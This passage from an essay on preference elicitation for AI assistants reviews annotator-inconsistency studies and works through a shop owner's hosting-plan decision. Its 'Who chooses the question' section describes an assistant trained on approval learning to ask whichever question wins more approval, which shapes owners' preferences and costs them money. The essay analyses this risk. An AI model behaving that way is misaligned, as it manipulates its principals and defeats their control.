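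This compromise is sensible if she has a stable value for an hour of downtime and both answers missed it by chance. If the prominence effect made downtime weigh more in the choice, the assistant should correct for that rather than average. If she had no exchange rate between dollars and hours, $4,600 is not an estimate of anything she wanted. She may also have chosen the plan with less downtime without considering the price. In that case, she might have picked it at $200,000 too, and the assistant can't work out an hourly rate from her choice. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that standard preference models often miss such shortcuts.

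### Ratings against comparisons

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was an early test of whether the format matters for feedback on AI responses. Some annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and others compared the same responses in pairs and could call them equal. The ratings and comparisons gave different results for 59% of 500 pairs.

That figure makes the problem look larger than it is. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. Among the pairs where neither format produced a tie, though, about a third had opposite winners, which is still a lot.

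Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so disagreement between people could explain much of the mismatch between the two. Even within the comparison task, a fourth annotator agreed with the verdict of three others only 63% of the time, with half a point given when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. How the format affected judgments is also unclear. Bansal and colleagues say that annotators reward dense responses when rating and accurate ones when comparing, but in an example they discuss, the annotators who compared liked the dense response and those who rated penalised it.

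The format also affected which AI system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by a language model, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When human judges compared the chosen responses with those of a reference system, the gain over unselected responses was 11.2 percentage points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.3 for the one trained on ratings. When humans rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer could conclude that comparisons are much better training data, or that the two are about equally good, depending on whether the judges compared or rated responses.

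### The same annotator twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how often individual annotators contradicted themselves. In PRISM, a collection of people's scores for AI responses, 20% of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges received scores at least 15 points apart (on a 100-point scale) from the same person. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs.

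Some of these pairs differed enough to justify different scores, so the researchers looked separately at 281 PluriHarms pairs that they judged to have the same meaning in different words. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator rated a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0.

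Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange differently on separate occasions. One annotator gave an AI's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They call 25 of these cases non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no opinion to report, and 14 constructed preferences. But they classified the cases largely by content, counting a greeting as a non-attitude and a question about a celebrity's character as a constructed preference. The scores themselves could equally come from someone who had a stable opinion but moved the slider carelessly.

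The researchers argue that the inconsistency is not simply noise, mainly because annotators who contradicted themselves more also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This could matter for safety training, but the lower ratings may partly result from the scale, which stops at 100. Someone who rates every dangerous request 100 is perfectly consistent, while a careless rater can err only downwards from 100, so random mistakes would look like leniency. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

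Wu tested whether people notice when someone misreports their choice. Fifty participants each made 20 choices between pairs of AI responses. After four of these choices, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants pointed out the switch in only 9% of the 200 cases. Some who said nothing may have noticed, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the switches. Wu also did not ask people to make the same choices again, so their original choices may have been stable. The result is more worrying for an assistant that asks its principal to confirm a summary of her wishes, since she may agree with a wrong summary.

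People may also reward features that nobody has asked them about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that response length was the feature most strongly associated with people's ratings, although the survey of their priorities hadn't asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for an equivalent increase in a measure of relevance. Longer responses may contain more useful detail, so this association isn't necessarily a bias. But a system given only people's stated priorities would have missed it.

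### Which format gives better answers

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human annotators, and the models' verdicts also depend on the format. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took responses that a model had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of verdicts when the model compared two responses, but only 9% when it scored each separately. When two responses were designed to be equally good, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases and comparisons in only 2% to 7%. Because separate scoring produces so many ties, it has fewer verdicts to reverse, which may explain some of the difference.

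*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two models gave paired responses nearly the same average scores on a ten-point scale. When the models had to choose between the responses, they still picked a winner, and often picked a different one when they repeated the comparison.

Other results favour comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), human experts judging paintings agreed with one another more when they compared two paintings than when they scored them one at a time, especially on the most vaguely defined criteria. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that for AI judges, the format matters more than the number of judges. Comparisons are more reliable, although the order of the two responses influences the verdict.

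These findings are compatible if comparing two responses magnifies any difference between them. This helps when the difference is subtle but relevant, and hurts when it is only a matter of style. Agreement between people is also a weak test of a format, because if everyone gives extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose, they will agree more without reporting their preferences any more accurately.

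A person's answer can also depend on what else is on the screen. According to *Compare without Despair* (2024), when two AI systems' responses are hard to tell apart, people's judgment of which system is better often depends on the particular pair they see. But the pairs contain different text, so one system may really have given the better response in one pair and the worse response in another. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) is closer to the decoy experiments. Language models' preferences between options changed when the researchers added or removed irrelevant alternatives, but this is evidence about AI judges, not about the people an assistant works for.

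### From annotators to principals

None of these studies had a principal instruct an assistant that then acted on her answer. The human participants judged text or paintings, usually for researchers, and were not choosing a hosting plan they would then have to use. The results therefore don't show how often a principal would contradict herself, or whether the form of the assistant's question would change what the assistant does for her.

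These differences could make a principal's answers more or less reliable. She knows her own business and has reason to think carefully, which should reduce noise. But preference reversals persisted in the earlier experiments with bets even when the stakes were large. She may also answer strategically if she knows the assistant will apply her answer elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention research in which people overrode their own judgment when they believed their responses would shape a learning system.

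Until someone runs such experiments with principals, we can only infer from the laboratory results which questions are most prone to these effects. The examples below do this for the woman with the online shop.

| What the assistant asks | What could distort the answer |
|---|---|
| Which of these two files did you mean? | Little beyond a slip, because she had one in mind |
| Do you want an aisle seat or a window seat? | Little, if she flies often |
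| Which hosting plan do you want? | Extra weight on downtime, or a third plan on the list |
| What is an hour of downtime worth to you? | Extra weight on money, or a number mentioned in the question |
| How much customer privacy would you give up for faster support? | She may never have compared the two |

The risk grows when the trade-off is unfamiliar, when the attributes have no common unit, and when the assistant drew up the options.

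### Whether intentions are easier to query than values

Some people would rather build AI systems that follow their operator's intentions than systems that pursue human values in general. One argument is that intentions are easier to query, because the operator, or principal, is a particular person and the system can ask her what she meant.

Much of what people ask an assistant to do supports the argument. Someone who wants an invoice sent by Friday has a definite aim and would describe it in much the same way however the assistant asked. Slovic confined the constructive view to complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, and sending an invoice is neither. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often keep the same goals while switching between ways of reaching them, so an assistant could learn the goal reliably even if the principal has no settled view about the means.

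Questions about values have most of the same problems and some additional ones. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. The researchers think unstable answers are especially common in judgments about values, while many judgments of clear differences in quality probably rest on stable preferences. The claim that intentions are easier to ask about than values is only comparative, so it can be true even if principals often contradict themselves.

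An assistant asks questions mainly when its instructions don't settle a decision. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions for the shop and her instructions settle 950 of them. It asks about the other 50, and in 20 of those the form of the question determines the answer. The form of a question then affects 2% of all its decisions but 40% of the ones it asks about. That 40% could rise as the assistant learns more of her settled aims and has less reason to ask about them. How easily she gives everyday instructions is therefore poor evidence about her answers to clarifying questions.

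When the format of the question decides which of two options she prefers, little is at stake if she is nearly indifferent between them. But in the hosting example, her price implies that the reliable plan would waste $40,000 a year, while her choice implies that it is worth the money. And if she has no exchange rate between money and downtime, she isn't indifferent in the ordinary sense. A $500 discount on one plan would decide the choice for someone who valued both equally, but it might leave her as unsure as before.

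A better defence is that asking can create an intention even when there was no earlier preference to report. Once she tells the assistant to buy the reliable plan, she intends it to do so, and it can follow that instruction without assuming she wanted the plan all along. It needs the readout assumption only to draw further conclusions, such as that avoiding an hour of downtime is worth more than $6,000 to her and that she would therefore want the backup service.

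This makes intentions easy to query, but it reduces the principal's control. If the assistant had asked for a price, it would have bought the cheap plan and could have claimed just as truthfully that it was acting on her answer. Whoever decides how the assistant phrases its questions has some influence over the intentions it then follows.

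## What an AI system can do when the answer depends on the question

The woman with the online shop chose the reliable hosting plan, which implied that avoiding an hour of downtime was worth more than $6,000 to her, but then named a price that implied it was worth $2,000. She still needs hosting, and her assistant could try to correct her answers for distortion, act only on what both answers support, help her form a more considered view, or teach her to answer in a way it can interpret. Which of these makes sense depends largely on whether she had a preference before the assistant asked.

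### Correcting for how people answer

If she has a stable preference and the format distorts it in a known way, the assistant can work backwards from what she said. This means adding a bias to the readout assumption. Let v be what avoiding an hour of downtime is truly worth to her, and b the distortion from each format:

answer to a choice question = v + b<sub>choice</sub>

answer to a price question = v + b<sub>price</sub>

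Suppose further questions show that she acts as if an hour is worth $7,000 when she chooses and $2,000 when she names prices. The assistant can tell that the two biases differby $5,000, but it cannot work out the true value, because it has two equations and three unknowns (the true value and the two biases). The true value is $7,000 if her choices are undistorted, $2,000 if her prices are undistorted, and $4,500 if the biases are equal and opposite. Asking in a third format would not solve this, because it would add another unknown bias along with another equation.

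The missing fact therefore has to come from something other than her answers. For the Stanford students who predicted the values of 12 companies, it came from the stock market. The shop's sales records might show how much past outages cost, which would help if she cares only about lost sales. Otherwise the assistant needs a theory of which question format to trust. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, which defends a different approach, warns that assumptions about how choices relate to underlying objectives may be impossible to verify.

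A better model of how people answer can still prevent gross misreadings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose a person compares two stretches of driving, each three moves long, that start ten moves from the destination:

| | Points so far | Moves still needed | Best possible final score |
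|---|---|---|---|
| Detour past two coins | −1 | 13 | 36 |
| Direct route | −3 | 7 | 40 |

Most systems that learn from such comparisons assume that people favour the stretch with more points so far, its "partial return". The usual Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that a person will pick the detour 88% of the time. Under another model, people favour the stretch with less "regret", meaning the one that falls less short of the best possible play. The detour falls four points short and the direct route none, so this model predicts that a person will pick the direct route 98% of the time. If she does, and the system assumes partial return, it will tend to infer that coins have negative value to her. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Knox and others found in 2022 that the regret model fits people's answers better and leads systems to learn reward functions closer to the intended ones.

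But they add that some gap always remains, because people differ and much of what affects their answers is hard to model. A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for the principal. Suppose shop owners' price answers are typically $3,000 an hour too low, but hers is only $500 too low. If the assistant adds $3,000 to her answer of $2,000, its estimate goes from $500 below the truth to $2,500 above it. And no correction helps if she had no exchange rate between money and downtime to begin with.

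### Acting only where the answers agree

An assistant can avoid claims about a hidden value by relying only on rankings that stay the same however it asks the question. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed an ordering of this kind for economists judging whether a policy makes someone better off. They treat people's choices themselves as a guide to welfare, whether or not those choices reflect some deeper objective.

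Bernheim and Rangel separate the options in a decision from its "ancillary conditions", such as a default or a number someone has just mentioned. These conditions may affect what a person chooses, but they shouldn't matter to anyone deciding on her behalf. They rank option x above option y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options and ancillary conditions are.

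It isn't always obvious what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision for the user. A car's colour is the same whoever picks the car, so it is part of the option. By this test, the format of a question is an ancillary condition, because it doesn't affect the plan once the assistant does the buying.

The ordering can't run in a circle, however inconsistent the person is. Take the woman whose regret led her to choose the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over $7, and $7 over the P-bet. If she picks the P-bet when offered all three, it still ranks above the $-bet, and the $-bet above $7, but $7 and the P-bet have no ranking because she has now chosen each with the other available. No other circle is possible either, because if every option in it ranked below another, a person offered all of them could choose none,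 and they have to choose one.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many pairs as possible without ever ranking another available option above the one she chose. This is attractive for an assistant that shouldn't second-guess its principal, but it can leave many pairs unranked.

The ordering is defined for choices, so to use it with hosting plans one has to treat a price as a statement about what she would choose. One plan then ranks above another only if it costs her less in total, including the downtime, at both $2,000 and $7,000 an hour. Here are five plans:

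| Plan | Price per year | Downtime per year | Total at $2,000 an hour | Total at $7,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | $29,000 | 14 hours | $57,000 | $127,000 |
| Cheap | $30,000 | 12 hours | $54,000 | $114,000 |
| Middle | $58,000 | 7 hours | $72,000 | $107,000 |
| Reliable | $90,000 | 2 hours | $94,000 | $104,000 |
| Premium | $110,000 | 1 hour | $112,000 | $117,000 |

Only four of the ten pairs of plans have a ranking. The cheap plan beats the bare one, and the premium plan loses to the cheap, middle and reliable ones. The assistant can rule out the bare and premium plans, but it still can't choose between spending $30,000, $58,000 and $90,000. It also can't decide on the backup service, which costs $4,000 for each hour of downtime it prevents.

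Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps as a consequence of respecting choices that conflict. They show that as an anchor influences choices less, the range of undecided options shrinks, until only the usual single best option is left. The method therefore gives less guidance the more the format affects choices. By the same rule, the people in the survey by Irwin and colleagues who chose cleaner air but priced the computer upgrade higher have no ranking of the two.

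Asking in more formats makes the gaps larger, because each format is another opportunity for her to pick the other option. Mistakes also make them larger. If she picks her preferred plan 95% of the time and the assistant asks 20 times, there is only a 36% chance that she picks it every time. The assistant would have to ignore occasional contrary answers, but it needs a theory of noise to decide how many.

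An assistant could also leave out questions that seem misleading. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts exclude choices made by people who are confused or manipulated, but want each exclusion justified. In their example, someone favours one option a day in advance and another at the time. Some would discount the later choice as a lapse of self-control, while others would discount the earlier one as too detached from the experience, and the choices themselves don't show which view is right. In the hosting example, the reliable plan comes out best if the assistant drops the price question, and the cheap plan does if it drops the choice question.

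### Helping the principal build an answer

If the woman has no exchange rate between money and downtime, the assistant could help her work one out. Gregory and colleagues proposed something similar in 1993 for surveys that put a monetary value on environmental damage. They thought people could care strongly about a lake or forest without having a dollar figure in mind.

In one experiment, people judged how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was, compared with a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but both groups gave almost the same multiples. The first group rated a death caused by alcohol at 0.91 times the standard, or $910,000, and the second rated it at 0.89 times, or $8,900. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' average multiples had a correlation of .94. The groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse, but their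 answers in dollars differed by a factor of about 100.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that survey designers should stop behaving like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and work instead "as architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". Their building method is multi-attribute decision analysis, which breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones and combines the results with an explicit formula. For the hosting decision, it might go like this:

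1. The assistant and the woman list everything about a plan that matters to her. Suppose this comes down to price and downtime.
2. She compares the full range of one attribute with the full range of the other. At first she says that cutting downtime from 12 hours to 2 is worth 1.5 times as much as cutting the price from $90,000 to $30,000, which implies $9,000 an hour. The assistant points out that she would then pay $27,000 a year to prevent three hours of downtime. She thinks that is far too much and changes her answer to 0.8, or $4,800 an hour.
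3. The assistant calculates the total cost of each plan. At $4,800 an hour the cheap plan is best, and the backup service is also worth buying.
4. It checks how far her answer could change before the decision did. The cheap plan stays ahead until an hour is worth $5,600, when the middle plan overtakes it.

The new rate is close to the $4,600 the assistant got earlier by averaging her two answers. But she has seen what the new rate implies and accepted it, whereas nobody had asked her whether she agreed with the average.

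With more attributes, the assistant has more to check. If she says that A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, the assistant should ask whether A matters eight times as much as C. The simplest formula adds up the values of the attributes, which works only if the value of one doesn't depend on the level of another. If she would mind downtime less with a better support team, the assistant has to build that into the formula.

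The method also separates facts from values. In Gregory and colleagues' proposal, scientists work out how many fish a spill kills, and the people affected say how much various losses matter to them. Similarly, the woman can say how much server failures matter to her without knowing what causes them.

All this takes time. Gregory and colleagues wanted an analyst to meet with up to ten groups of three to seven people, and they didn't know of anyone who had yet used the method for such a survey. An AI assistant could do the analyst's part cheaply, but it would still need the attention of the person it works for, and few people would give that much attention to booking a flight.

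A deeper weakness is that another careful assistant might lead her to a different rate. If it had started from the price of the backup service, she might have settled on $3,000 an hour and passed all the same checks. Gregory and colleagues concede that every method of eliciting values affects those values, surely including their own, but they argue that theirs at least leaves a record others can examine. And if she already had a firm preference, a long interview could talk her out of it.

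Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extend the architectural comparison by calling for a "building code", a set of guidelines to prevent common faults in constructed answers. They say the code has to depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. An assistant predicting which plan a user will click on tomorrow may do best with her first reaction, distortions included. If it is setting a rule that will govern her purchases for years, the answer she gives after more thought seems a better basis.

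Medicine raises a similar problem about consent. Slovic notes that letting patients decide is meant to protect physicians from the charge of imposing a treatment. If physicians help form their patients' preferences, as Douglas MacLean argues, they also help produce the consent, which weakens that protection. An assistant that drew up the list of attributes and chose where to start is in a similar position when it points out that the user approved the purchase. MacLean offers no simple rules for physicians, but he thinks their conversations with patients must be longer and more interactive than usual.

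Slovic suggests that patients and physicians weigh different reasons until they have a rationale for acting, and he accepts that different rationales could be equally legitimate. The assistant could also repeat its main question a week later, before she signs a contract, because the students who chose between imaginary jobs soon returned to roughly their earlier ratings. If her answer had returned to $2,000 an hour, the assistant would have reason to doubt that the interview had settled anything.

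### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Developers can try to get people to answer in the way a model assumes, rather than change the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with the vehicle game. They taught participants the rules and the value of each object, then asked them to compare pairs of routes. They tried to get some participants to answer by partial return and others by regret, and did not try to influence a control group.

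The researchers checked whether the intended model predicted the answers better than it predicted the control group's answers. They also had a system learn a reward function from the answers, worked out the best way to drive under that function, and checked how often this driving was close to optimal under the real rules.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Did answers fit the intended model better? | Did the system learn a better reward function? |
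|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes for both | Yes for both |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes for both | Worse for partial return, better for regret |
| Taught it in one game and tested people in another | 10 | Yes for partial return, no change for regret | Yes for both |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Slightly for partial return, no significant change for regret | Yes for both |

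The display had a strong effect, although nobody told participants to use the numbers on it. But a developer could rarely offer such a display, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function the system is meant to learn. Training is more practical, but the researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people. Participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating.

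Changing the question takes almost no effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return.

In a further experiment, with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They asked some participants "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to how promising the vehicle's position was at the end of each route. The wording did not have that effect to a significant degree, but it did shift answers significantly towards regret. Even researchers who designed a question to influence people in a particular way could not reliably predict its effect.

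This game makes it easier than elsewhere to judge whether answers that fit the model are truer to the person, because the researchers had taught everyone what the coins and the destination were worth. People who had learned to calculate partial return gave answers that fitted the model better, but the system learned a worse reward function from those answers. The researchers attributed this to the partial return model, which can leave it unclear which reward function produced the answers. In the second game, training in regret didn't improve the fit, yet the system learned a better reward function.

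No one has taught the shop owner what an hour of downtime is worth to her. Suppose the assistant trains her to divide a plan's extra price by the hours of downtime it saves, and to buy whenever the result is below $4,000. Her answers will fit its model almost perfectly, and it will infer that an hour is worth $4,000 to her, even though that number came from the training. Training her only to do the division would be safer, because it makes the plans easier to compare and lets her decide what an hour is worth.

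Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend the second kind of training, meant to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. This makes sense if the values already exist, but if they don't, teaching someone a method of comparison may also settle what she wants. The discovered preference hypothesis offers little support for this training, because Plott had in mind practice in which people learn from the consequences of their decisions, whereas this training teaches them a formula. The researchers also excluded comparisons that participants marked "can't tell", although such answers could be the best sign that a person has no ranking of two options.

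Deliberately asking several different questions and keeping the answers separate may be more promising. A person might say she would rather win a lottery than lose it, but also say that buying the ticket was a mistake when asked about the decision. These answers don't conflict, and an AI system that recorded which question produced each one would learn more than it could from either alone.

### Who chooses the question

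In all of these approaches, the assistant or its developers make a decision that can change the answer: how much bias to correct for, which formats have to agree, where an interview starts, or what to teach. This becomes dangerous when the assistant is rewarded for approval. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of shop owners and rewards it whenever an owner approves of a purchase. Owners approve 90% of the time after a choice question and 75% of the time after a price question, perhaps because they are easily satisfied with the reason "it has less downtime." The assistant will learn to ask the choice question, even if nobody intends it to, and many owners will pay an extra $60,000 a year for the reliable plan.

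The higher approval could also mean that the choice question gets closer to what owners want, and the approval rates would be the same under either explanation. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that a system judged only on whether it satisfies the preferences people express can succeed by shaping those preferences.

They propose to include the person's preferences among the things that a system's behaviour can change:

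(x<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub>, b<sub>t+1</sub>) ~ P(· | x<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, b<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b her beliefs. All three may change at the next step, depending on what the system does (a) and how it presents information and asks questions (m). An ordinary reward model has a fixed reward function in place of θ, so it can't represent a question that changes what she wants. Kanwal and Tran separate a from m because they expect designers and institutions to control how the system interacts with people, but an assistant that writes its own questions controls both a and m.

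Kanwal and Tran build on work by Carroll and colleagues, who found that training methods differ in which of a person's changing preferences they favour. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences she had early on. RLHF favours those she has after interacting with the system, which gives the system a reason to influence them. Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious rule, under which a system may take an action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following this rule would often do nothing. If the shop owner's possible preferences disagreed enough, she would have no hosting.

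Kanwal and Tran would rather permit influence within limits. One limit is on regret in the everyday sense, meaning that the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she looks back with the preferences she has at the end. But the system may have shaped those preferences, so an assistant that persuades the owner that reliability matters above all else will pass the test when she looks back on her expensive plan. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on the distortion of beliefs. These might catch this case, but someone would have to decide how to measure both and how much to allow. They describe their proposal as a sketch and have not tested it on a working system.

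*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) had already argued against treating preferences as the target of alignment. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected would agree on. A standard for purchasing assistants might require them to tell the principal when her answers conflict and show her what each would cost, and forbid them from choosing a question because of the answer it tends to produce. An assistant could follow this standard without knowing whether she had a preference before it asked. But the people who negotiate such standards also have to be asked what they want, and their answers may depend on the question too.

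Developers could measure how much their questions influence the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2026 work by D'Alonzo and colleagues that treats preference modelling as a form of survey design, and survey researchers routinely test different wordings on random groups. If 70% of owners bought the reliable plan after a choice question and 30% after a price question, the developer would know that the format could change the purchase for at least 40% of them. It could then choose one wording and keep it while training the assistant on approval. The question would still influence the answers, but outsiders could inspect it, and the assistant could no longer earn more approval by finding a more persuasive wording.
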